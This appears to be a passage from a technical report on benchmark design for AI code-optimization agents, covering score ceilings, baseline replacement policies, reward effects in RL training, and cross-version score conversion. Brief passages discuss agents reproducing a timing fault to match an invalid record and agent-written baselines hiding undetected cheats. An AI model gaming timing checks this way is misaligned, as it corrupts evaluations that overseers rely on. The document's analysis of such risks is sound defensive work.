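where $p$ is the share of the gap to the bound that the agent has closed. Each halving of the remaining gap earns 0.23. Closing 50% therefore earns 0.23, 90% earns 0.77 and 95% earns 1. Unlike the SOL-ExecBench score, this reward doesn't flatten as a result approaches the bound. The clip at 1 stops it at 95%, so closing 99% scores no more.

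A ceiling set just above the best known result goes out of date and caps the score, just as any other reference solution does. With a margin of 0.37%, an agent can reach the ceiling by improving only slightly on the cheapest known building.

Estimated ceilings depend on the designer's model of what is possible. The factor of 6.64 for the graphics task comes from a cost model whose estimates range from 3.7 to 8.3. On a simple linear scale starting at 1×, a program that used 5 times fewer instructions would score 0.71 with the chosen ceiling, 0.55 with the highest estimate, and 1 with the lowest.

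The two author targets depend most directly on judgement. For the aircraft task, the top score is based on reference values that the author calibrated by hand, and one of 112 attempts, a design by Claude Fable 5.2, has already reached that score. For the task of speeding up text generation by guessing several tokens at once, the target is a level reported for an existing method, though the task's format allows better results.

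Of the 26 ceilings, 14 are based on best known results, model estimates or author targets, and most of the engineering bounds also require an estimate. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that some ceilings may be out of reach and others may be exceeded, so the scores give only a rough comparison of the remaining room for improvement. The clip has had little effect so far. Fable 5.2 has the highest mean score, 54.6%, and its best of eight attempts on each task averages 68.3%.

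The ceilings also influenced which tasks entered the benchmark. Cole and colleagues rejected a task if a frontier agent's average over three attempts reached two-thirds of the way from the baseline to the ceiling. With a higher ceiling, the same average covers a smaller fraction of that distance, so a task with an overestimated ceiling was more likely to be accepted.

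## When and how to replace a baseline

A hardware limit can fix the top of a scale for years, but most scores also start from a baseline, and the designer has to decide when to change it. Re-baselining means replacing or re-measuring the anchors of an existing task. A designer can leave the baseline alone, re-run its code on every machine, publish dated versions, replace it once drift passes a threshold, or update it to each new best result. Many benchmarks mix these policies.

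### Never changing it

This policy needs no trigger or procedure and has no running cost. It suits a single training run, or a comparison of two agents tested in the same month. It fails gradually and without warning, because a score of 2× looks the same whether the baseline is new or three years old. Printing the baseline's date and software versions next to the score takes almost no effort and lets readers guess how stale the baseline is.

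### Re-running the same code

In *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing agents that optimize code, the evaluator times the baseline and the agent's program on several inputs of different sizes. For each input, it divides the baseline's median time by the program's, and the task's score is the geometric mean of these speedups. The evaluator times the baseline again in every evaluation.

As the agent's program gets faster, timing the baseline takes up a larger share of the total measurement time. If the program is 4 times as fast as the baseline, that share is 80%. This hardly matters for a kernel that runs in milliseconds, but it does for a training program that runs for hours.

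A partial run can sometimes replace a full one. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) adapted AlgoPerf's time limits, which assumed eight V100 chips, to one or two of the newer A100s. It ran 5% of the training steps on the A100s and multiplied each limit by the ratio of the new time per step to the original.

Gao and colleagues plan a slower version of the same policy for CANN Bench. They keep each baseline time in a versioned file beside its task and recommend CANN 9.0.0 or later for reproducing the times. They also plan a tool that will regenerate the times as CANN and the hardware change. This will correct for drift, but it won't tune the baseline programs or add methods published since they were written.

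### Publishing dated versions

Each dated version of a benchmark fixes the tasks, baselines and software together, and every score is reported with its version number. A calendar date, new hardware or a committee's decision can trigger a new version. Scores within a version stay comparable, but each new version requires work from the organisers, and its scores cannot be compared directly with earlier ones.

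After AlgoPerf's first contest, version 0.5, Kasimbeg and colleagues recommended newer, more cost-effective hardware, and shorter time limits because many entries had finished well before the deadline. Version 1 replaced the eight V100 chips with four A100s. They adjusted the time limits using the first contest's results, then calibrated them for the new chips. They also added a language-modelling task, for a total of nine. They reran the first contest's baseline under the new rules, and it finished ahead of both Muon entries.

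Version 1 also gave entrants more control over batch normalization, a technique that rescales a network's intermediate values using running averages. A revised entry for the optimizer Schedule-Free AdamW used this control to fix a fault in the earlier entry, and came first. Any difference between its results in the two contests would therefore reflect both the better entry and the changes in rules, hardware and time limits.

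Benchmark updates often bundle changes in this way. Between versions 1.0 and 1.1, *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up whole applications, revised its task descriptions and correctness checks and switched evaluation platforms. Two models also got a new harness (the software that runs them), and two others got a new setting for how much they reason. Its developers rule out comparing scores across the two versions. A difference between those scores wouldn't show how much each change contributed.

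MLPerf Training, a benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how fast computer systems, not AI agents, train models to a target accuracy. The score is a time in minutes with no baseline in the formula, so the organisers replace whole tasks on a regular schedule. A working group can add at most two tasks per round and usually aims for one or none. Planning starts 28 weeks before the deadline. A task force drafts the new task, and an advisory board, meant to bring in opinions from outside the competing companies, has to approve it. The model is final 20 weeks before the deadline and the code is complete 16 weeks before, after which the rules allow only bug fixes. Rounds are about six months apart, so planning for one begins before the previous one is over.

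The table shows the fastest times that NVIDIA reported in three successive rounds, in minutes.

| Task | v5.0, June 2025 | v5.1, November 2025 | v6.0, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 20.8 | 10 | 7.07 |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| DLRM-DCNv2 (recommendations) | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| R-GAT (graphs) | 0.84 | 0.84 | – |
| RetinaNet (object detection) | 1.4 | 1.4 | – |
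| BERT (language) | 0.3 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion v2 (images) | 1.04 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | 5.2 | 4.46 |
| FLUX.1 (images) | – | 12.5 | 17.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | – | – | 2.02 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | – | – | 7.43 |

Only three of the seven tasks in v5.0 remained a year later, and the two later rounds each added the maximum of two tasks. Two of the three remaining tasks take less than a minute, so speed alone didn't determine which tasks were removed. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025), the replacements for BERT and Stable Diffusion v2 better represent current technology for the same purposes. MLCommons (2025) explains that leading image generators had switched to a different architecture since Stable Diffusion v2 was added to the suite in October 2023. The two tasks MLCommons (2026) added in v6.0 reflect a similar shift in language models,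 towards designs that use only part of the network for each token.

Even the remaining rows need careful comparison. The time for FLUX.1 rose from 12.5 to 17.1 minutes, but NVIDIA used 1,152 chips for the faster result and 512 for its later one.

### Waiting for drift to pass a threshold

Oliaro and colleagues decide when to replace the references in FastKernels by measuring drift. A daily automatic job checks for new vLLM releases. When it finds one, it runs the reference models under that release on each type of chip and calculates a drift coefficient for every model family. If any family moves by more than 10%, the researchers prepare a new FastKernels release with updated references. Over the 127 days of their vLLM comparison, one family crossed this threshold on the H200 and two did on the B200, so they allow at most four months between releases.

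The same data could justify a shorter interval. If the drift had built up evenly, the family that gained 15% on the H200 would have passed 10% after about 87 days, and the language models on the B200 would have passed it after about 33. Real drift comes in jumps, so these figures are only illustrative.

Checking for drift takes little time and compute compared with testing agents again. The five agents' campaigns in FastKernels took 6,914 agent-hours and 41.9 billion tokens. Repeating them for three releases a year would take more than 20,000 agent-hours. Timing the agents' old kernels against the new references takes much less, but it doesn't show what the agents would have written if they had been given those references. Each agent receives the baseline's code as part of its task, so a better baseline also gives it a better starting point.

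A 10% threshold is well above the measurement noise, so false alarms are unlikely. But drift could reach 9% without triggering a release, which is more than the agents' whole effect on language-model serving (at most 6%).

Averaging over a family can also hide changes. If one of five models in a family became 1.5 times as fast while the other four stayed the same, the family average would not change by more than 10%. Qwen3-VL-235B lost 17% of its throughput on the H200, while its family lost only 2%. The trial also covered only 13 of the benchmark's 47 model architectures. A published technique has no effect on the check until vLLM adopts it.

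### Moving to the best result so far

A designer can also replace the baseline every time someone beats it. In the tasks that Zhao and colleagues built from the NanoGPT speedrun, each one starts from the previous record's program.

AlgoPerf's scoring rule has a similar effect without anyone replacing a baseline. It divides an entry's training time on each task by that of the fastest entry. If an entry takes 12 hours and the fastest takes 10, the ratio is 1.2. If a new entry then finishes in 8 hours, the older entry's ratio rises to 1.5, and its score can fall although its training time is the same.

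In SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues use two programs where many benchmarks use one. A public PyTorch reference defines what the kernel must compute, and a faster, private program sets the scoring baseline. Lin and colleagues may replace the private program when a stronger one becomes available, but they give no schedule or threshold. A person has to review every proposed replacement. If the baseline comes close to the hardware limit, the researchers treat the problem as solved and stop evaluating new kernels for it.

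An agent can't copy a private baseline, so strengthening it raises the standard without helping the agent, whereas in FastKernels a stronger baseline also helps the agent. However, outsiders can't inspect a private baseline for mistakes or reproduce the score on their own machines.

### What a new baseline does to an agent in training

Replacing the baseline during training can suddenly lower the reward for the same work. For example, the program that runs for 100 seconds as first written runs for 32 seconds with current tools and published techniques. If the reward is plain speedup, an agent's 25-second version earns 4 against the old baseline and 1.28 once the 32-second version becomes the baseline.

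How much harm a baseline change does depends on the training method. Some methods learn to estimate the reward to expect, and reinforce an attempt only if its reward exceeds the estimate. The difference between the two is called the advantage. If the estimate has settled at 4 when the baseline changes, the advantage of the next attempt is its reward minus 4.

| Program's time | Reward, old baseline | Advantage before the change | Reward, new baseline | Advantage just after | Advantage once the estimate is 1.28 |
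|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 s | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.8 | −3.2 | −0.48 |
| 25 s | 4 | 0 | 1.28 | −2.72 | 0 |
| 20 s | 5 | 1 | 1.6 | −2.4 | 0.32 |

Just after the change, training discourages all three programs, including the 20-second one, the agent's best. If the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards each new reward, its error takes 22 attempts to shrink to a tenth of its original size. With many tasks, the estimate has to adjust to each one separately, because their baselines change by different factors. Even after the estimate adjusts, the 20-second program's advantage is only about a third of what it was, so this task influences training less than before.

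Group-relative policy optimization avoids this problem when the reward is plain speedup, because it compares attempts at the same task with each other. The three programs get advantages of −1.30, 0.16 and 1.14 with either baseline. But this works only if all attempts in a group use the same baseline. If the evaluator scores the 25-second program against the old baseline and the 20-second program against the new one, they earn rewards of 4 and 1.6, and training favours the slower program.

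A new baseline can also help. If the reward is pass/fail for beating 100 seconds, all three programs pass and the model learns nothing. Lowering the threshold to 32 seconds makes the 40-second program fail, so the model again has a difference to learn from.

### When the baseline follows the agent's own record

A developer might keep this difference alive by always using the agent's own best time as the baseline. Suppose the agent earns 1 for setting a new record and 0 otherwise. If its ability stays the same and no two times are equal, the fastest of all its attempts is equally likely to be any of them. After $N$ attempts, a group of 16 more therefore contains a new record with probability

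$$\frac{16}{N+16}$$

About 10% of groups contain a nonzero reward after 144 attempts, and about 1% do after 1,584. The reward therefore nearly vanishes unless the agent improves fast enough to keep beating its luckiest earlier attempts.

Paying for the size of each improvement raises another problem. If every new record earns the ratio of the old time to the new one, an agent that becomes 4 times as fast in one step earns 4. An agent that gets there in ten equal steps earns about 1.15 each time, or 11.5 in total, so it pays to divide an improvement into small pieces. Logarithms remove this incentive. If $T_0$ is the original baseline and $T_1, \dots, T_n$ are the successive records, then

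$$\ln\frac{T_0}{T_1} + \ln\frac{T_1}{T_2} + \dots + \ln\frac{T_{n-1}}{T_n} = \ln\frac{T_0}{T_n}$$

The total depends only on the first baseline and the last record, as long as the training method doesn't discount later rewards.

An invalid record does more lasting damage. If a timing fault makes a 20-second program appear to take 2 seconds, the baseline becomes 2 seconds. Programs that really take 20 seconds then earn a speedup of 0.1, and the easiest way to match the record is to reproduce the fault. More attempts won't correct this, because the record can only get faster. Ordinary timing noise also lowers the baseline, since the fastest of many timings is partly luck. A developer can limit both problems by timing a record-setting program again on another machine and using the median of the new runs as the baseline. Saving the previous baseline lets the developer undo the change.

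### Between runs, or with stored attempts

The simplest protection is to change baselines only between training runs. The developer freezes every anchor during a run, then starts the next run with new anchors and a fresh estimate of expected reward. Average reward then means the same thing throughout a run. But if a run is long, the agent may keep earning reward for catching up with known techniques. The developer can watch for this by also scoring some programs against a current baseline, without using those scores for training.

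The alternative is to change the baseline during a run and re-score the stored attempts. If only the baseline's time has changed, this takes one multiplication per attempt. For example, when the baseline drops from 100 to 32 seconds, a 4× speedup becomes 4 × 32/100 = 1.28×. The developer needs stored running times for this, because a reward clipped at 3× is 3 for both the 25-second and the 20-second program. SOL-ExecBench's evaluator reports times in milliseconds and leaves scoring to a later step, which makes re-scoring easy.

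A new library or chip can change the programs' times too, so the developer has to run them again. Kevin's final training run produced 512 kernels per step. If compiling and timing a kernel took ten seconds, rerunning the kernels from 100 steps would take 142 GPU-hours. Rerunning all 290 attempts in AI4AI-Bench could take up to 3,480 GPU-hours.

Re-scoring helps most with methods that keep using old attempts, such as a search that builds on an archive of its best programs. It also lets a developer correct the estimate of expected reward before training continues, but it can't undo earlier training on the old rewards. For a method that uses each attempt only once, waiting until the next run to replace the baseline takes less work and loses little.

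### Baselines written by AI agents

AI agents can remove one of the main causes of undertuned baselines, the designer's limited time. Lin and colleagues used them to build SOL-ExecBench's scoring baselines. For each problem, several agents worked independently on the PyTorch reference with a fixed budget of time and money. The next group could build on any of the valid solutions, and after a set number of rounds, the fastest valid program became the baseline. In FastKernels, Claude Code worked on 133 kernels for a median of about seven hours each, which is more time than most designers could spend on every task.

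The agents' tools limit such a baseline. Lin and colleagues allowed their agents to use only PyTorch and standard Python packages, but submissions may also use lower-level languages such as CUDA, so a submitting agent can gain an advantage from its choice of language. However, submissions can't use CUDA streams, which let a GPU run several operations at once. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some kernels may therefore be unable to fully reproduce the baseline.

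The ability of the system that writes the baseline matters even more. On fused operations in FastKernels, correct kernels from the agent Dr. Kernel averaged 0.59 times the speed of production kernels, while those from another agent, AKO, averaged 3.35 times. A kernel as fast as the production one would therefore score about 1.7× against a baseline written by Dr. Kernel and about 0.3× against one written by AKO. The comparison is rough because the averages cover 18 operations for Dr. Kernel and 64 for AKO.

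If a developer let each new model rewrite the baseline, scores would measure progress since the last model rather than progress over what people can do. Under SOL-ExecBench's formula, each new model that only matched its own baselines would score 0.5, however much faster its kernels had become. If the same model also powers the agent, the baseline and the agent's solutions will both lack any technique the model can't produce, and the developer could detect the remaining room for improvement only by comparing them with an independent solution or a hardware limit.

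The baseline is also more likely than an average accepted program to contain an undetected cheat, because the developer selects the fastest candidate and cheating makes a program look fast. Suppose 1% of accepted candidates contain an undetected cheat that makes them faster than any valid one. If the developer chooses from 50 candidates, the baseline is invalid with probability $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 40%. Human review is practical after selection, because a reviewer has to inspect only the fastest program for each problem.

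A program that passes inspection on its own may still fail inside a complete model. Oliaro and colleagues installed 10 sets of winning kernels in 11 complete models, and only 22 of the 110 combinations ran correctly without changes. Many kernels had passed every isolated test but crashed on input sizes the tests had not produced, or conflicted with the model's compiler. A designer therefore also has to run an agent's kernel inside its intended model before adopting it as a production baseline.

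## Comparing scores from before and after a change of baseline

Each new baseline interrupts a series of scores, and AI developers' reports already contain many such breaks. Dong and colleagues reviewed 57 model cards, the documents developers publish with new models, for flagship models from seven laboratories between 2024 and 2026. They counted an agent benchmark result as comparable if the same laboratory had tested its previous flagship on the same benchmark, version, subset of tasks and harness. Only about a third of a card's agent results met this standard.

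Re-baselining causes only some of these breaks. Laboratories also drop a benchmark because its answers have leaked into training data or it no longer distinguishes between the best models. The last flagship card with a score on SWE-bench Verified appeared in April 2026, when the benchmark's top ten agents all solved 76% to 80% of its tasks. The count shows how rarely two successive cards can be compared directly, whatever the reason.

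### Averages that survive a new baseline

Agents A and B each work on two tasks. A's programs take 10 and 40 seconds, and B's take 20 and 25 seconds. Both baselines take 100 seconds at first. Then someone writes a better program for the first task, and that baseline falls to 20 seconds.

| Agent and baselines | Task 1 | Task 2 | Mean speedup | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, old baselines | 10× | 2.5× | 6.25× | 5× |
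| B, old baselines | 5× | 4× | 4.5× | 4.47× |
| A, new baselines | 2× | 2.5× | 2.25× | 2.24× |
| B, new baselines | 1× | 4× | 2.5× | 2× |

By mean speedup, A leads before the change and B leads after it, although neither agent's programs have changed. The slow baseline on task 1 had made that task count for more. By the geometric mean, A stays ahead by the same factor, 1.12. With baseline times $b_i$ and program times $t_i$ on $n$ tasks,

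$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{b_i}{t_i}\right)^{1/n} = \frac{\left(\prod b_i\right)^{1/n}}{\left(\prod t_i\right)^{1/n}}$$

The numerator is the same for every agent, so it cancels when we divide A's score by B's. New baselines multiply all the scores by one constant, here $\sqrt{20 \times 100}/100$, or 0.447. A benchmark's maintainer could use that number to convert a whole leaderboard without looking up individual tasks. Fleming and Wallace argued for averaging normalized results this way in *How Not to Lie with Statistics* (1986).

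A stable ranking isn't necessarily the one a user needs. A's two programs take 50 seconds in total and B's take 45, so someone who has to run both once should choose B. The geometric mean ranks A first whatever the baselines are, because halving the time of a short program counts as much as halving the time of a long one. Total running time doesn't depend on the baseline either, and it measures what this user cares about.

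The cancellation also requires a valid result from every agent on every task. A third agent might solve only task 1, in 10 seconds. If the average leaves out failures, this agent scores 10× with the old baselines, twice A's score, but 2× with the new ones, which is below A's. In FastKernels, Oliaro and colleagues average an agent's speedups only over the models that still work with its kernels. A new baseline for a model that some agents break could therefore change how the agents rank by speedup. Their default ranking multiplies speedup by correctness and coverage, which penalises the failures, but the baselines still don't cancel.

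### Scores that don't convert

Other scoring rules give different results for the same two agents. The table adds reference solutions of 10 seconds for task 1 and 20 seconds for task 2, which stay the same throughout. Each score is an average over the two tasks.

| Scoring rule | A, old baselines | B, old baselines | A, new baselines | B, new baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized gap | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
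| Speedup, at most 3× | 2.75 | 3 | 2.25 | 2 |
| Pass at 2× or more | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Under the first two rules the lead passes from B to A, the opposite of what happened to mean speedup.

On a single task, anyone who knows all the anchors can convert a normalized gap. The old score $s$ and the old anchors give the agent's result, and the new anchors turn that result into the new score:

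$$s' = \frac{J_{\text{base}} + s\,(J_{\text{ref}} - J_{\text{base}}) - J'_{\text{base}}}{J'_{\text{ref}} - J'_{\text{base}}}$$

But the anchors differ from task to task, so no formula can convert an old average score into a new one. Two agents with the same old average can have different new averages, depending on which tasks they did well on. The log-ratio score has the same problem, because each task has its own denominator.

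Clipping loses information even on a single task. With the old baseline, A's 10× and B's 5× on task 1 are both recorded as 3×. With the new baseline they should become 2× and 1×, but the records don't show which 3× is which. Pass/fail results can be converted only for programs that failed. The 2× bar on task 1 moves from 50 seconds to 10, so a program that failed the old bar also fails the new one, but a program that passed the old bar may pass or fail the new one.

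### Reference machines in SPEC CPU

Computer engineers have been replacing baselines for decades. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit whose members include hardware vendors and universities, has issued seven suites of processor tests since 1989. In the recent suites, a computer's score on each program is the time a reference machine took divided by the time the computer takes. If the computer runs several copies at once, this ratio is multiplied by the number of copies. The overall score is the geometric mean of the program scores.

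| Suite | Chip in the reference machine | Year of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| CPU 2000 and CPU 2006 | 300 MHz UltraSPARC II | 1997 |
| CPU 2017 | 2,100 MHz UltraSPARC-IV+ | 2006 |
| CPU 2026 | Ampere eMAG | 2019 |

SPEC's reference machines were old from the start. The one for CPU 2017 used an 11-year-old chip. An old reference does no harm here because scores have no cap and the reference times cancel when two computers' geometric means are compared. SPEC points out that any two computers would keep the same relative performance with a different reference machine. If only the reference machine changed between suites, one constant would convert every old score.

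SPEC changes the programs too. CPU 2026 has 52 benchmarks, up from 43 in its predecessor, and SPEC (2026) raised one group's memory use from 16 to 64 gigabytes. A computer with a fast processor and slow memory may therefore do worse on the new suite than its old score suggests. SPEC provides no formula for converting scores between the suites, and expects lower scores on the new one, partly because the new reference machine is faster.

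The new reference machine's score on the old suite is not a reliable factor for converting scores between the two suites. The reference machine for CPU 2017 had scored 78.8 on a part of CPU 2006, but SPEC explains that this score came from running eight copies of each program on eight cores, while the reference times come from one copy on one core. Even if the conditions matched, the factor would reflect only that machine's performance on two different sets of programs.

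SPEC's rules forbid comparing results from different major releases, except to show long-term trends. People may do this using "bridge" systems, which are computers tested on both suites, as long as they make clear that the result is approximate. The conversion factor depends on which computer is used as the bridge. If one computer scores 60 on the old suite and 30 on the new one, the factor is 0.5. If another scores 80 and 32, the factor is 0.4. An old result of 50 would then convert to 25 using the first computer or 20 using the second.

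Errors also build up when scores are converted across several suites. *The SPEC Benchmarks*, a collection of notes on these tests, covers conversions for four successive changes between 1989 and 2006. If each conversion factor were uncertain by 10%, the combined uncertainty would be about 20% with independent errors, and up to 46% if all the errors were in the same direction. A kernel benchmark with a new release every four months would go through four changes in 16 months, compared with 17 years for SPEC.

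SPEC's rules for replacing a benchmark suite help produce machines with scores on both the old suite and the new one. Three months after announcing CPU 2026, SPEC began to require a CPU 2026 result with every CPU 2017 result submitted to its website. It retired CPU 2017 on 17 November 2026, and anyone who publishes a new score on that suite now has to disclose that it is retired. A vendor therefore can't quietly report only the suite that favours its product. When CPU 2017 was new, SPEC also encouraged licensees to run it on older machines, which gave the new series scores for earlier hardware. SPEC had published more than 43,000 CPU 2006 results by the time CPU 2017 replaced that suite, so there were many older scores to compare with.

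A ranking can stay the same even when a change makes the old and new scores incompatible. ServeTheHome ran CPU 2026 on desktop chips from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA and found much the same order as before. But it used one general-purpose compiler, and vendors' own compilers could change the order.

Geekbench, a consumer benchmark from Primate Labs, resets its scale with each major version. In Geekbench 5, a score of 1,000 matched Intel's Core i3-8100. In Geekbench 6, a score of 2,500 matches the much faster Core i7-12700. The workloads also changed, so multiplying an old score by 2.5 doesn't convert it into a new one.

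### Dividing by a drift coefficient

When the tasks stay the same and only the baseline's software changes, a more precise conversion is possible. If a software release changes the baseline's time from $T_b$ to $T_b'$ and the agent's from $T_k$ to $T_k'$, the new speedup is

$$S' = \frac{T_b'}{T_k'} = \frac{S}{d} \times \frac{T_k}{T_k'}, \qquad d = \frac{T_b}{T_b'}$$

where $d$ is the drift coefficient. In FastKernels, Oliaro and colleagues estimate the new speedup as $S/d$, which assumes that the agent's kernel takes the same time as before. This is reasonable for a kernel that does all its own work. If the kernel calls the updated library and also gets faster, the estimate is too low.

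Because it uses one coefficient per family, the estimate also assumes that every model in the family drifted equally. The table shows the estimate applied to an agent that achieved twice the throughput of the March release of vLLM.

| Model and chip | Family's coefficient | Model's own coefficient | Estimated speedup | Speedup from own coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, B200 | 1.44 | 2.8 | 1.39× | 0.71× |
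| gpt-oss-120b, H200 | 1.09 | 1.04 | 1.83× | 1.92× |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, H200 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 2.04× | 2.41× |

In the first row, the family's coefficient makes kernels that are now slower than the production software look 39% faster. If the coefficient is a geometric mean, these errors would cancel in a geometric mean over exactly the models used to calculate it. But the coefficient for language models covers only three of the benchmark's seven language models. The drift measurement already produces a figure for each model, so using that figure instead would remove this error without further measurement.

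### Running old agents on new tasks

A drift coefficient can't make scores comparable when a new version adds tasks. The most reliable solution is to run every old agent on the new tasks, but this can take thousands of agent-hours, and some of the old models may no longer be available.

A few agents may be enough. Dong and colleagues divided ALE-Bench into an old half and a harder new half, and linked the two through three reference agents with results on both. The link came within 1 to 3 points of the accuracy of re-running every old model. They relate this to test equating, which examiners use to compare students who sat different versions of an exam. A simple form of equating matches the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group that took both versions:

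$$y = \mu_{\text{new}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{old}}}\,(x - \mu_{\text{old}})$$

If three reference agents score 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 on the old version and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 on the new one, the mean falls from 1.0 to 0.5 and the spread halves. An agent that scored 1.2 on the old version would then get 0.6 on the new one.

The method assumes that other agents would respond to the new tasks as the reference agents did. If all three reference agents come from one developer and share a weakness in, say, memory management, a new version with many memory-bound tasks will look harder than it is for other agents. The formula is also unreliable for agents that score far outside the reference agents' range. The ALE-Bench result is a favourable case because both halves consist of the same kind of programming contest.

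Another way to link two versions is to keep some tasks in both. Scores on these common tasks, which all agents have, show how much of a difference between versions comes from the agents. But the common tasks have to remain equally hard. If their solutions enter later models' training data, those models will do better on them than on the new tasks. Equating will then overestimate both the difficulty of the new tasks and the ability of the later models.

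A task can also change while keeping its name. SPEC kept some programs from CPU 2017 in CPU 2026, including the electromagnetics simulation fotonik3d, but gave them new workloads or newer source code. SPEC warns that these programs may perform differently in the two suites, so they can't serve as common tasks. If the score has a cap and new agents always reach it, the common tasks show only that these agents are good enough to reach the cap.

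### Keeping the old anchors and the raw times

A designer can avoid most conversions by keeping the old baseline beside the new one. With the dated anchors that Dong and colleagues recommend, two versions of a benchmark can then share one scale. In the example from the first section, the original program takes 100 seconds, the best known techniques bring it down to 32, and the agent reaches 25. The two speedups are linked by the ratio of the baselines:

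$$\frac{100}{25} = \frac{100}{32} \times \frac{32}{25}, \qquad 4 = 3.125 \times 1.28$$

The 4× score can be compared with earlier scores, and the 1.28× score measures the agent against current knowledge. Reporting both takes little more work than timing one extra program.

But a newer library can speed up the original program, so continuing the old series exactly also requires the old library and a machine that can run it.

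The most flexible approach is to record the running time itself, along with the hardware, the settings and the version of every library. Anyone can then calculate scores against any baseline timed under the same conditions, or average the scores differently. For example, SPEC's (2016) result file for the CPU 2017 reference machine lists 1,591 seconds and a ratio of 1.00 for a test of the Perl programming language. It also lists the hardware as available from February 2007 and the software from July 2016. These dates show that SPEC measured its old machine with recent software, which the ratio alone would not show.

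SPEC made such records hard to omit. From CPU 2017 on, a build fails unless the tester's configuration makes the compiler print its version, and published results need an automatically generated description of the system. For an AI agent, a useful record would also include the model, the harness, the time and token budget, and the failures. The designer should store the program too, because a raw time doesn't show how long the program would take on another chip, and someone would have to run it again to find out.

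### Stitching many benchmarks together

Statistical stitching links benchmarks that have no tasks or baselines in common. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives each model $m$ an ability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The model's expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

which is 50% when ability equals difficulty. A computer chooses all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the formula fits the known scores as closely as possible.

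The formula can link two tests through a model that has taken both. Suppose both slopes are 1 and model Z scores 88% on the old test and 12% on the new one. Its ability is then 2 units above the old test's difficulty and 2 units below the new test's, so the new test is 4 units harder. If model X scores 50% on the old test and model Y scores 50% on the new one, Y is 4 units more capable than X, even though they never took the same test. The same calculation works for the old and re-baselined versions of one benchmark if they are treated as two separate tests.

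The comparison depends on models like Z. The study used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes about the organization, reports that Anthropic built an internal version of the index with many benchmarks of its own. Few scores link Anthropic's benchmarks to the public ones, so the internal and public index numbers aren't directly comparable.

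The formula also assumes that one number describes a model's ability. Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. If the models used to link two benchmarks are unusually good at one of them, the link will be wrong for other models. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* instead gives each model four ability scores, which can capture such specialisation but require enough data to estimate four numbers per model.

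Difficulty is hardest to estimate for new benchmarks, because most models score close to zero on them, and in that range a large change in ability barely affects the score. Epoch AI thinks its difficulty estimates for these benchmarks are probably too high for this reason. A newly strengthened baseline that almost no agent can beat would create the same uncertainty.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this approach to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. Only differences between abilities affect the predictions, so the scale needs two fixed points. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also shows why equal percentage gains on two benchmarks can reflect different gains in ability. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, so a model has to gain only about 13 points of ability to rise from 20% to 80%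 on it, compared with about 35 on WeirdML.

Unlike a frozen score, an ECI value can change after publication. Each update fits all the data again, so a model's value may shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Epoch AI may also revisit the two fixed points. A reader comparing two values should therefore take both from the same update.

In a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a reader asked how the index would work once today's benchmarks were saturated. The reader suggested adding older, already saturated benchmarks and extending the index to models from before 2023. That would be a good test of whether the method can keep scores on the same scale when all the benchmarks are replaced.

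Stitching is of limited use for speedups because the index accepts only scores between 0 and 1, and an uncapped speedup can exceed 1. The share of tasks on which an agent beats the baseline would fit this range, but it doesn't show by how much. When the baseline changes but the tasks don't, stored running times give a more accurate comparison with fewer assumptions.

### Continuity or current relevance

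Tracking AI progress requires scores that mean the same thing from year to year. Suppose an agent's speedup over a fixed baseline would go from 2× to 4× to 8×. If the designer doubles the baseline's speed before the third measurement, the published scores are 2×, 4× and 4×, and progress seems to have stopped. Individual benchmarks saturate too quickly to show a long-term trend, so Epoch AI combined benchmarks into a single scale and estimated that the ability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

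Continuity has little value, though, once a score has stopped registering improvement. If every new model passes a capped task, for example, every new score is 1. A buyer also learns little about current software from a long series of scores if the tasks are drawn from old software. SPEC makes a similar argument for its newest suite, which it presents as a response to changes in hardware and software. SPEC has a financial interest in that argument, since it sells the suite to new commercial customers for $3,000. But its practice also supports the argument, because it has kept reference machines for years after they became obsolete while replacing programs that no longer represented current computing.

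For a training reward, keeping the baseline current matters more than keeping scores comparable over time, because the reward only has to distinguish between current attempts. An outdated baseline is most harmful when the reward is pass/fail or clipped. If the reward is simply the speedup over the baseline, the main benefit of updating the baseline is that the agent can start from the better program instead of earning reward for rediscovering it.

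A developer can update the baseline and still compare scores over time by calculating two scores from each run. The reward uses the current baseline, and a progress chart uses the stored running times and a frozen baseline. The chart should use a fixed set of tasks outside training, because otherwise scores could rise just because the agent had learned the training tasks.

The old baseline should take priority where people have tied a decision to it. In Anthropic's test of training speed, a 4× speedup represented four to eight hours of skilled human work. With a faster starting program, the threshold could have stayed at 4×, but a person would have needed longer to reach it.
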